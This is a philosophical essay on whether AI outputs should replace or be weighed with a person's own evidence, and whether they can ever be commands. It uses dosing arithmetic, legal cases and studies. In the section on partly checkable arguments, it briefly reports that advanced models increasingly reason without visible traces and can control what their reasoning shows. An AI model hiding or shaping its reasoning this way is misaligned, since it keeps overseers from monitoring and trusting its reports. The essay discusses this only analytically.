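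Regan could explain away any guilt the officer felt the same way he explains the driver's hesitation at the red light in the desert. This is less convincing if the town's residents voted for the housing rule. They could complain that she put her own judgment above theirs on a question where each of them had an equal say. Their complaint is about how she treated them and doesn't depend on whether the rule was good evidence of who should get the flat.

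Hurd would reply that a rational person values taking part in political decisions only because it leads to better results. But a resident would have a serious complaint if officials threw away her ballot uncounted, even if her vote could not have changed the outcome.

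## Whether an AI's answer should replace a person's own evidence or be added to it

Regan's view leaves open how evidence from an expert should affect the evidence a person already has. In the dose example, the doctor's own reading of the records favours the usual dose. Even if the AI system has theoretical authority, that doesn't settle whether she should combine her reading with the output or set her reading aside when she forms a belief about the dose.

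Raz thought a person should set her own evidence aside when she has expert advice. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes a 2009 passage in which Raz says that people benefit from such advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. Regan could accept this, since it concerns only belief.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski developed Raz's idea into a theory of authority over belief in a 2012 book. She argues that people cannot avoid trusting their own faculties, and that consistency then commits them to trusting other people too. In her theory, if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out herself, that other person is an authority for her. The authority's belief then replaces her own reasons on the question.

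Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that when an answer replaces a person's own reasons, she still has those reasons and may still be aware of them, but she no longer weighs them. McMyler notes that Zagzebski applies this theory of replacement to thermometers and GPS devices as well as people, so it could apply to an AI system whether or not the system can testify.

The main argument for replacement is the one Raz used against overruling a better judge, as in the case of the mushroom picker and her guide. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which the task is to predict whether the next light to flash will be green or red. The light is green 75 percent of the time. People tend to predict green about 75 percent of the time, while rats predict it every time. The rats are right 75 percent of the time and the people only about 62 percent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because the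 people try to guess when red will flash and have no way to tell. Someone who occasionally overrules a better judge, with no information about when that judge goes wrong, makes the same mistake.

Although Lackey rejects Zagzebski's theory, she gives a good example in its favour. Suppose she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and a colleague is good at it. If she weighs her colleague's word against her own impressions, she relies on the same faulty judgment. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa, who thinks moral advice is useful because it lets people stop reflecting before they rationalise it away.

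### Adding the expert's word to them

Lackey sees experts as advisers whose word a person should weigh with everything else she knows. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence on the subject, she has no evidence left for rejecting it.

Zagzebski discusses a similar case, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann defends pre-emption himself, but in *Preemptive Authority* he thinks this reply fails, because the patient would have to reject the doctor's authority using the same reasons that the doctor's word has replaced.

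A patient who weighs evidence avoids this difficulty, because she starts out almost certain that nobody needs 4,000 pills an hour and will remain so after a usually reliable doctor prescribes them. However, Grundmann points out that true claims can also seem absurd to people who don't know the field. Suppose someone ties a rope tightly around the equator and then lengthens it by 12 metres. Most people expect the gap between the rope and the ground to be close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round (12 divided by 2π). A feeling that something is absurd should therefore count for little in a field where such feelings are often wrong.

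In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) adds that experts don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but the instructor may never have considered these calculations.

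Jäger also reports an argument by Katherine Dormandy about cases of agreement. Suppose the doctor already has a good reason to halve the dose when the system recommends halving it. Her reason and the output together seem to support her belief better than the output alone, yet full replacement requires her to stop relying on her reason. Defenders of pre-emption answer that the expert has probably considered that reason, so the doctor would be counting it twice. Jäger finds it hard to see what would be counted twice, since the fact that an expert found the reason convincing is different from the reason itself.

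He is also concerned with understanding. A good teacher usually wants her pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, and they can't do that if they simply replace it with her conclusion.

### When an expert's word defeats other evidence

McMyler doubts that Raz's kind of pre-emption makes sense for belief. Exclusionary reasons concern action, and refraining from acting on a reason is something a person can do. But evidence bears on whether a claim is true. Believing one thing because of another is not a claim, so McMyler cannot see how there could be evidence for or against it.

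Constantin and Grundmann's account of pre-emption in *Epistemic Authority* avoids this problem. They treat an expert's belief as an undercutting defeater, which is evidence that a person's grounds for a belief do not properly support it. In Grundmann's example, Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. She hasn't said that they are another colour, but their looking red no longer gives Fred any reason to think they are red.

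Grundmann argues that an expert's word can replace a layperson's evidence because it shows that someone with better judgment has already evaluated that evidence. He imagines a pupil, Sara, whose everyday experience suggests that two events either happen at the same time or don't. She learns that Einstein denied this. Einstein knew about everyday experience too, so she is probably making a mistake if she lets it make her less confident than he was.

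The argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacked, that he relied on grounds outside physics, or that the same evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion. Grundmann also limits which evidence an expert's word defeats. People may still use logic, evidence from other fields and the opinions of other experts, and a patient in pain may reject a doctor's claim that she feels none. So an AI output might undercut a doctor's reading of records that the system has also processed, but it would not undercut what a patient told the doctor about an unrecorded allergy.

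Grundmann allows that when the grounds for thinking someone an expert are weak, his word only partly defeats other evidence. The same should be true when the grounds are strong but the expert is fallible. A system that is right nine times out of ten is sometimes wrong about records the doctor also has, and her own reading of them may catch some of those mistakes.

### The dose in numbers

Suppose the doctor must choose between the usual dose and half of it, and that each is equally likely to be right before anyone looks at the records. The system is right in 90 percent of such cases and the doctor in 70 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. A thousand cases would then divide like this:

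| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 630 | 270 |
| **System wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The doctor and the system disagree in 340 cases, and the system is right in 270 of those, or about 79 percent. A doctor who weighs the two opinions correctly will therefore follow the system whenever they disagree, just as she would if its output replaced her own view. On these assumptions, this holds whenever the system is more reliable than the doctor.

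Weighing and replacing still leave the doctor with different degrees of confidence. If she replaces her reading with the output, she will be 90 percent confident in it every time. If she weighs the two, she will be 79 percent confident when they disagree and about 95 percent confident when they agree, since both are right in 630 of the 660 cases of agreement. Dormandy's point about agreement is correct here. The difference can also affect what she does next. Suppose a repeat blood test is worth the delay only if the chance of a wrong dose is above 15 percent. When she and the system disagree, weighing puts that chance at 21 percent, so she should order the test. If she had replaced her own view, she would put it at 10 percent and skip the test.

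Now suppose the patient has told her about an allergy that is missing from the records, and she is right 97 percent of the time in cases like this. If the system is still right 90 percent of the time, then in a thousand such cases, there would be 27 where only the system is right and 97 where only she is. When they disagree, the system is right about 22 percent of the time, so she should overrule it.

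Even 22 percent is probably too high, because a system without information about the allergy is likely to do worse than usual when the allergy matters. This is easy to overlook when the system is very good. If the doctor uses an overall accuracy of 99 percent, the same calculation gives the system a 75 percent chance of being right when they disagree. But the 99 percent figure may come almost entirely from patients with complete records.

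The sum can also go wrong if the doctor misjudges her own accuracy. Suppose she is right 70 percent of the time but thinks she is right 95 percent of the time. She would then estimate that the system is right in only 32 percent of their disagreements, so she overrules it, although it is right in 79 percent. If she does this every time, she will choose the right dose in 700 cases out of a thousand instead of 900.

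A small number of such errors can cancel the benefit of justified exceptions. Suppose the doctor has special knowledge in 100 cases out of a thousand and is right in 97 of them, while the system would be right in 90. She gains seven correct doses by deciding those cases herself. If she is right 70 percent of the time overall, she is right in about 67 percent of the other 900 cases. If she mistakes 31 of those for special cases, she loses everything she gained.

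This is a good practical argument for replacement. The doctor needs to know only that the system is better than she is to replace her judgment with its answer, whereas weighing the two opinions correctly requires knowing how reliable each is in cases like this one. But as with Regan's indicator-rules, the argument concerns how she should decide, and her own evidence may still count. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties people could have towards experts if they reject pre-emption. One plausible duty is to give their own opinions no more weight than their record supports.

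### Mistakes in common

The doctor and the system use the same records, so their errors are probably not independent. If somebody else's blood test is in the patient's file, it may lead both to a wrong answer. The next table keeps their reliability at 90 and 70 percent and changes only how often they are both wrong.

| Cases in 1,000 where both are wrong | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
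|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent errors) | 79% | 95% |
| 75 | 90% | 90% |
| 90 | 95% | 88% |

When the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is less reassuring because they may both be wrong. The system is also more likely to be right when they disagree, because fewer of its mistakes occur in those cases.

When both are wrong in 75 cases, the doctor agrees with the system three quarters of the time whether it is right or wrong, so her opinion should make no difference to her confidence. Full pre-emption is correct in this situation. Lackey and Jäger are right about situations in which a person's own judgment helps to separate an expert's good answers from the bad ones. A hospital could find out which situation its doctors are in by recording their opinions before they see the output, and later comparing both with the correct dose.

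A second opinion from another AI system requires similar caution. If the two systems learned from much the same data, their agreement may provide little more evidence than a single output. And if the doctor sees the output before she reads the records, her agreement may only reflect its influence on her.

### Lange's conditions for deference

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies this debate to AI systems. Lange thinks some of them are "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are more reliable than their users in a particular field. He denies that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons, and argues that the usual objections to replacement are even stronger for AI. A system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. Systems that shape what people read can entrench errors in ways that are hard to notice. And if a doctor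 abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained output, the output gives her no other reasoning to rely on.

Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view, on which a user adds the output to her other evidence. He says she should withhold or revisit her deference in four kinds of case:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system. For example, a doctor might ask about a baby's dose when the hospital has tested the system only on adults.
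- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the missing allergy.

In all other cases, she defers.

That default brings Lange's view much closer to replacement than his definition suggests. Suppose the doctor reads the same records as the system, reaches a different answer, and finds that none of the four conditions applies. Under Lange's rule, she should defer, and her own reading should neither affect her conclusion nor make her less confident in it. Grundmann would give her the same advice, and his version of pre-emption has similar exceptions for unshared evidence, questions outside the expert's field, and disagreement among experts.

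Grundmann's and Lange's views would differ once an exception arose, such as a patient's allergy that the doctor knows about but that is missing from the records she shares with the system. On Grundmann's view, she should take the allergy into account, but her own reading of the shared records remains defeated. Lange allows her to weigh all her reasons against the output, or to give the system the new information and ask again. Asking again is usually better because it combines her information with the system's greater reliability.

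*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises several qualified versions of pre-emption, some for failing to explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule can explain this only when one of his conditions applies. He could follow his definition more closely by keeping the rule about what to do and adding that the doctor's own reading should affect her confidence. She would then follow the system when it disagreed with her but also order the repeat blood test.

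His condition about conflicting authorities is sensible on either view. Jäger says that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80 percent of the time an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. If two such people disagree and their errors are independent, the better one is right only 53 percent of the time, so it makes sense to look for more evidence.

Lange also expects his view to stop experts from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. But a doctor could follow Lange's rule for years without working out a dose, and noticing that an allergy is missing takes much less skill.

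Relying on a 2024 report, Lange writes that AI still struggles with complex reasoning, competition-level mathematics and strategic planning. The claim about mathematics is out of date. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) describes manuscripts in which an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems.

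Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning, which can include doubts about an answer. However, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Lange's concern about opacity is therefore still reasonable, though it doesn't apply equally to every output. His four conditions don't depend on the outdated remarks, since even an excellent system can't take account of an allergy that nobody has recorded.

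### Knowing how reliable a system is

To decide whether to defer, a user needs some idea of how reliable the system is. Raz similarly requires that people be able to know whether a practical authority is legitimate. Placani argues that Raz's own theory makes this requirement hard to meet. If people do better by treating an authority's directives as binding, they have a reason to act as if it were legitimate, which Raz himself distinguishes from a reason to believe that it is. Placani illustrates the distinction with Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes that a very tall ladder is stable but won't rely on that belief until he has checked.

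Her objection is weaker against theoretical authority. If a system has been right for 90 percent of doses like this one, its record is direct evidence that its next output is true. The doctor doesn't have to show that the system is legitimate, because its authority consists in its reliability. But the doctor can still use Placani's distinction. When a system is the best guide available but not a very good one, she may act on its output without believing it.

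Measuring an AI system's reliability requires comparing its outputs with answers obtained in another way. Suppose a hospital checks 50 recommendations and finds that 45 are right. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the system's reliability runs from about 79 to 96 percent, so the test doesn't show whether the system is more reliable than a doctor who is right 85 percent of the time. If 450 out of 500 are right, the interval runs from about 87 to 92 percent, which is enough to show that the system is more reliable than the doctor.

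No such comparison is possible in some subjects. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify when we have an independent and uncontroversial check on who gets things right, and that morality has none. A blood test can show that a dose was too high, but no test shows whether a doctor should share every suspicion with a frightened patient. A hospital could therefore have excellent evidence that a system gives reliable advice about doses and very little evidence that it gives reliable advice about honesty.

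Without an independent check, people can also trust the wrong source for reasons that seem good to them. Lackey objects to Zagzebski that someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that she will do best by believing what they believe, because they taught her the standards she judges by. Someone who tests an AI system's answers only against its other answers has a similar problem.

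Voting rules are much easier to check, because election offices publish them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, so the average was a poor guide to the accuracy of Claude and Copilot, though perhaps not of ChatGPT.

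Such differences can change what a user should believe. Suppose a voter who is right about such things 70 percent of the time thinks she can still register, and a chatbot's answer is that she can't. On the same assumptions as in the first dose example, a chatbot with ChatGPT's error rate would be right 79 percent of the time when it disagreed with her, and one with Claude's would be right only 46 percent of the time. She should believe the first chatbot but not the second, though in either case she would do better to look up the deadline.

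Even separate figures for each chatbot may not apply to a particular user. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it has improved Copilot's answers about elections. Ideally, a user would have a figure for the current version, the interface she uses and the kind of question she is asking.

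### An answer and a proof

Users can check some outputs without knowing how reliable the system is. Someone who hears only that OpenAI's model has solved a mathematics problem has to rely on the model's record or on the word of people who have read the manuscript. A mathematician who can follow the proof has an argument that supports the conclusion no matter who or what produced it. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Even a good record could not make up for a mistake in the proof.

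The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that can be checked in Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone who runs the code no longer has to trust the model that wrote the proof, but she still has to trust Lean and check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper.

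The choice between replacing and adding matters much less once someone has checked a proof, because the model's reliability then adds almost nothing to their evidence. The output likewise added almost nothing once the doctor had found the patient's kidney problem herself. If the mathematician had expected the opposite result, the proof gives her a reason to change her mind that doesn't depend on anyone's authority. But a computer check may not give her the understanding that Jäger values, since she can know every step is valid without seeing why the result is true.

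Few practical decisions can be proved correct, but an AI's output can still include an argument that the user can partly check. If the AI recommends halving a dose because of a blood test, the doctor can check the name on the test, the result, and whether the kidneys remove this drug from the body.

The doctor may not know whether the system actually reached its recommendation this way. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. That is a serious problem if she uses the explanation to learn how the system works, but less serious if she treats it as an argument, because the blood test supports halving the dose however the system arrived at its output. But a sound argument can leave out something important, such as another drug the patient is taking. To judge how likely that is, she must rely on the system's record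 and on what she knows about the patient.

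## Whether an AI output can be more than evidence

So far, the doctor has used the AI system's output as a guide to what she should believe about the dose. If the hospital's chief physician ordered her to halve the dose, Raz would say that the order also gave her a new reason to act. Regan denies that the chief physician's order gives her such a reason, so he would deny it of the system's output too. Several of his opponents have grounds for agreeing with him about the system, because they think a command must come from someone.

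### What a commander has to intend

Enoch introduces his account in *Giving Practical Reasons* with an example in which he asks you to read a draft of his mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you. You had no reason to read it before he asked, and now you do. Enoch explains the change by the asker's intentions and the norms that already apply between the two of you.

Kokešová quotes his conditions, which cover commands as well as requests. A gives B a reason in this way when:

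- A intends to give B a reason to do something, and communicates this intention to B.
- A intends B to recognise the intention.
- A intends B's reason to depend, in an appropriate way, on B's recognising it.

The chief physician meets these conditions if she wants the doctor to halve the dose because she said so, and wants the doctor to see this. An AI system that returns "halve the dose" meets them only if it has intentions about the doctor's reasons and about what the doctor recognises. Kokešová reports that on Enoch's account only persons can give reasons in this way, because doing so requires a will of one's own. Animals, things and the weather can at most trigger reasons that people already have, as a raincloud triggers someone's reason to stay dry.

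Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no genuine mental states, though he grants that nobody can be certain and that some theories of mind would allow them. If he is right, an AI output isn't a command and is closer to what Enoch calls epistemic reason-giving. For example, a doctor who alerts a patient to an illness points out a reason for treatment that the illness has already triggered, rather than creating one. Regan thinks human directives work this way too, apart from their causal effects.

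Intentions create reasons only against a background of norms, and an AI system that acquired the right intentions would not acquire that background along with them. In McMyler's *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014), a man orders someone over whom he has no authority to hand over a wallet. He may have every intention on Enoch's list, but his order gives the other person no reason to comply.

### Obeying a person and reading an instrument

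McMyler writes mainly about the philosophical anarchist, who thinks that ordering people to do something never by itself makes it what they ought to do. The anarchist may still take orders seriously. Wolff describes a passenger on a sinking ship who does as the captain says because disobeying would add to the confusion. The passenger would do the same if people were following another passenger's orders. On this view, orders are at best reliable indicators of what to do, and people should treat them "just as we treat the output of ordinary impersonal instruments".

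McMyler thinks the evidential view is mistaken about people, because he regards authority as a transaction between one person and another. A captain might well resent a passenger who listened to him as she would listen to a siren. But there is nothing wrong with treating a thermometer as an instrument, and the same seems true of treating the output of a system without a mind that way. So McMyler's objection, though serious for human authority, has little force when the source is an AI system.

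### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines can't assert things, let alone give commands. They start from the widespread view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They then take up the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that a person who asserts something commits herself to defending it with reasons and to acting accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, which shows that the child doesn't grasp what the words mean. Since nobody can hold a machine to commitments of this kind, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that its outputs are not testimony.

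They compare AI outputs to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A person has to vouch for an output before it can justify a belief or an action. If someone challenges her, she can't just answer that the machine said so, because that would at best excuse her. She needs reasons for relying on the machine, though these need not include an explanation of how it works. It may be enough that a person of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably over time.

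Sparrow and Flenady overstate their case when they say that outputs are evidentially worthless unless a human being vouches for them. They accept Brandom's point that a listener can infer from a parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. The evidential view needs only that inference. If no human vouches for an output, nobody has to answer for it. This can matter a great deal to a patient who gets the wrong dose. It can also matter to the doctor, and Sparrow and Flenady rightly worry that organisations will hold people responsible for outputs they could not check.

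*Artificial Persons* (2026) rejects the view that machines cannot be moral agents. It argues that AI systems could have the capacity to form judgments and limit their actions in light of moral norms, and that current systems already partly have it. Sparrow and Flenady doubt that anyone could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. But *Artificial Persons* points out that people can sometimes tell when a system isn't acting from a given reason, which suggests that they could also tell when it is. Sparrow and Flenady also note that ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red. Driverless cars can, so machines may come to back up their words with actions, as people do.

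If an AI system became a responsible agent, its outputs might count as testimony, but that would not make them commands. Similarly, a human doctor is responsible for the advice she gives her patients, but she is not commanding them.

Some people already treat AI outputs as assertions. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which concerns outputs about AI systems' own inner states, argues that these people must do so consistently, and that they need a principled reason to accept outputs on one subject while dismissing them on another. Someone who treats outputs as instrument readings has such a reason when tests have shown that the system is reliable on the first subject and no one has tested it on the second.

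### Authority in a functional sense

One can doubt that AI has even theoretical authority. Doctors, for example, want to know what causes an illness, and a system that finds statistical patterns may not identify causes. On this view, the system is a tool, and medical practice should take precedence over its outputs.

A thermometer doesn't supply causes either, but its reading is still excellent evidence of a fever. Causes become important when circumstances change. The philosopher Babushkina imagines someone who will adopt an animal if it is a dog, and who must rely on an AI system to tell dogs from wolves. The system has a high success rate, but only because every wolf in the pictures used to build it stood in snow. It could mistake a wolf on grass for a dog, and the person could then adopt a wolf. Babushkina argues that making decisions responsibly with AI requires people to evaluate their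 reasons for acting. Here that would mean asking whether the success rate holds for pictures like the one of this animal.

Rico Hauswald thinks that AI systems can have theoretical authority, which he and others call epistemic authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the problem Hauswald wants to solve. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands far more than a novice, which requires beliefs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to have no beliefs, yet people rely on them much as novices rely on experts. One could deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or, as Hauswald does, change the standard view. On his account, deferring to a source means treating facts about it, such as its outputs, as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. Lange also favours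 a functional account. He thinks that AI systems already serve as authorities so plainly that this counts against any theory that requires authorities to have beliefs.

Bell objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. It would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, because they are a reliable sign of it. Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines" and that they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. Philosophers usually use "bullshit" to mean talk produced without concern for whether it is true. But a source can be reliable without that concern, as a thermometer is, so the first of Mizrahi's objections depends on how often the models are wrong. The second raises the same issue as the testimony gap.

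Hauswald's definition matters to the dispute between Regan and Raz mainly because it is close to Regan's idea of an indicative reason. Hauswald treats authority as a matter of strong evidence, and argues on that basis that AI can be an authority. If he is right, AI outputs can be very good evidence, but that does not bring them any closer to being commands.

Bell prefers to leave the definitions unchanged and treat AI systems as if they were human witnesses whenever this helps to answer a question. Someone choosing between two systems, for example, can compare their records and look for bias, as she would with two human experts. Bell also lists ways in which the comparison fails, including that an AI system can't be sincere and that it makes no sense to resent one. These differences hardly affect whether its outputs are good evidence, but they matter much more for practical authority, at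 least if Darwall is right that such authority rests on accountability.

### Raz's test without a will

AI has a better chance of practical authority under Raz's normal justification thesis. The thesis is about persons and their directives, but its only condition is that people do better by treating those directives as binding, and it doesn't mention a will. If the doctor would make fewer mistakes by treating the system's outputs as binding, the system seems to meet this condition. Star and Delmas have already allowed that an alarm clock might meet it.

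In "Authority, Law and Morality" (1985), Raz argued that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they ought to behave. On this account, an AI output that expresses nobody's view would not bind anyone. A hospital could present an AI's outputs as its own view, but any authority would then belong to the hospital.

It is hard to see why a service should require somebody's view. Suppose two hospitals use the same dosing system. In the first, the output goes straight to the doctor. In the second, it goes to a pharmacist, who always adopts it as his own view and passes it on to the doctor as an order. Both doctors prescribe the same doses and make the same mistakes, so they comply equally well with their reasons. If only the second doctor is under practical authority, it can't be because she gets a better service.

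So Raz would have to either keep the requirement that a directive express someone's view, and admit that authority depends on something besides service, or drop it and accept that a device can have practical authority over people. Regan doesn't face this choice. On his view, both doctors have equally good evidence about the dose, and the pharmacist's will adds nothing to that evidence, although the second hospital has another person who must answer for mistakes.

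### Decisions people should make for themselves

Under Raz's independence condition, producing better results is not enough for authority in some matters. Suppose an AI system could predict very accurately which of two careers would suit a person better. If making her own choice matters more than choosing the better career, the system has no authority over that choice, however accurate its predictions are.

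The condition doesn't block the inference about doses. A patient wants the right amount of a drug and cares little whether his doctor works it out unaided. But he may care a great deal about deciding for himself whether to take a drug that would prolong his life but leave him confused. So within a single consultation, a system might have authority on one question, if Raz's other conditions are met, but could not have it on another.

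The condition applies equally to wise people and AI systems, so it can't explain why an AI system would lack practical authority over doses if a human expert had it.

It also limits only authority, so the woman choosing a career may still consult the system and give its prediction some weight. But if she always did what it recommended, she would lose much of what made the choice worth making herself. Regan can explain this without an additional condition. If making such choices oneself is valuable in itself, losing that value is an intrinsic reason against adopting the rule "take the career the system recommends", and she has to weigh that reason against the better results.

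### A schedule that employees must follow

Some AI outputs give the people they affect no evidence to weigh. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to work the shifts its scheduling software assigns, and the software gives Marta Saturday night. The assignment is hardly evidence that she should work on Saturday rather than Sunday, because the software may have picked between them at random. But if she stays home, she lets her colleagues down and breaks her agreement with the hospital.

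Marta would be in the same position if her manager had drawn names from a hat, and the order would clearly have come from the manager, not the hat. The manager would have intended to give a reason to whoever's name came out, and for the nurses to recognise this. A manager can meet Enoch's conditions without knowing in advance whose name it will be. Kokešová describes how such reasons can form a chain. By signing a contract, an employee promises to follow her manager's orders, and each later order triggers the reason she gave herself by promising. The schedule only adds another link to this chain.

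*Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right* (Himma, 2026) supports the conclusion that the authority belongs to the hospital. Himma treats authority as a social fact, whether or not it is morally legitimate. In his view, an institution's norms confer authority, as a sports league's rules allow a referee to bind the players. The people subject to it must at least behave as if they found the claim to authority plausible, which is why captors have power over their hostages but not authority. Some penalty must also deter enough disobedience, though it can be as mild as a failing grade.

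Hospitals have norms and penalties of this kind. A hospital could even write into its rules that the software has the right to assign shifts. But Himma thinks that to claim a right is to express a belief about what one has a right to. If the software has no beliefs, somebody else must be making the claim.

This also affects how Marta should read the schedule. If it puts her on two wards at once or gives her a thirty-hour shift, she can reasonably say that the hospital didn't mean this, though she couldn't appeal to what the software meant. For Regan, Marta's duty to work an ordinary shift comes from her promise and her colleagues' reliance on the schedule. The output is more than evidence here, but only because of what people have agreed to and come to expect.

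People can exercise authority through AI less visibly by deciding which moral rules it will follow. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers how anyone could justify imposing such rules on others. Decisive evidence about what people ought to do would justify it, but nobody has such evidence. Supporters of democratic control want everyone affected to have a say in the rules, so that a political justification can make up for the missing theoretical one. Regan's view explains why developers' moral opinions don't bind users when those opinions are poor evidence of what is right, but not why a vote would help, unless voters tend to be right or people have come to rely on the result.

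### One factor among several

Institutions often say that an output only informs a human decision. Courts and legislators have tested this claim in different ways.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge gave him six years in prison and mentioned his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. Loomis objected that he could not check the rating because the company kept its method secret, and that the rating relied on data about groups.

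The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may consider the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report that includes a score must include a warning to judges about the score's limitations.

These restrictions protect defendants, but they make the score an odd kind of evidence, because if it may never change whether or how long someone is imprisoned, it has no use in deciding those questions. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, in which case he did not need to mention it. The court did allow scores a larger role elsewhere, for example in setting the conditions of probation.

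The EU Court of Justice looked at how much an output influenced decisions in practice. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused someone a loan on the basis of information from SCHUFA, which would not explain in detail how it had calculated the applicant's score. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

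Suppose a bank's policy lists a credit score as one of five factors, but the bank refuses 98 out of every 100 applicants who have a low score and do well on the other four. The policy then misdescribes how the bank decides. Following the score might still be a good indicator-rule for the bank if low scorers rarely repay their loans. The SCHUFA judgment also applies to accurate scores, because it concerns what the companies owe the applicant, not whether the bank has good evidence. The judgment doesn't make the score a directive, since a score can determine whether someone gets a loan without being an instruction to anyone.

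Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human supervision of high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design them so that supervisors can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the danger of over-relying on them, and disregard or reverse any output. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

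A supervisor who can reverse any output is not bound by it, but Article 14 doesn't specify how often she should reverse one. A doctor with a good rule about doses could accept nearly every output and still comply. But her hospital could undermine the article by requiring a written explanation only when she departed from the system. She might then treat the outputs as orders, which would come from the hospital rather than the system.

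### Handing over larger decisions

On Regan's view, an AI system with far better judgment than any government would produce better evidence about which policies work, but this would not give it a right to obedience. Under Raz's independence condition, governing a country would also differ from driving a car. A passenger loses little by letting a self-driving car choose its lane, but citizens may have reason to govern themselves even if an AI system would do it better.

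Many uses of AI fall between driving and governing, though. Software that allocates public housing completes a task, but it also applies a policy about whose need matters most. Residents could vote on the policy and leave the software to apply it. Eventually, two families will apply for the same flat in circumstances that the policy doesn't cover. If the software chooses between them and nobody reviews the choice, the residents will have handed over some of the policymaking too, perhaps without deciding to.

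## What experiments show about weighing and following AI advice

Raz's argument against overruling a better judge includes the empirical claim that people who weigh that judge's view against their own do worse than people who simply follow it. Regan could accept this claim as grounds for an indicator-rule, so testing it could not show whether directives create reasons. But experiments could show whether a doctor should let a good AI system's output replace her own reading of the records, and how much worse she would do by weighing the two.

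Hardly any experiments make the obvious comparison between people who weigh AI advice and people who follow it. Most compare people who have AI advice with people who don't, and some also measure how well the AI does alone. When the task is a choice between fixed answers, the AI's own score is a useful stand-in for following, because someone who adopted its every answer would get exactly that score.

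### Doctors, AI systems and the two together

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, added in 2026, in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with ordinary reference sources, two with chat access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. An automated grader compared the plans with specialists' ratings of what would help or harm the patient. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than many AI systems did alone.

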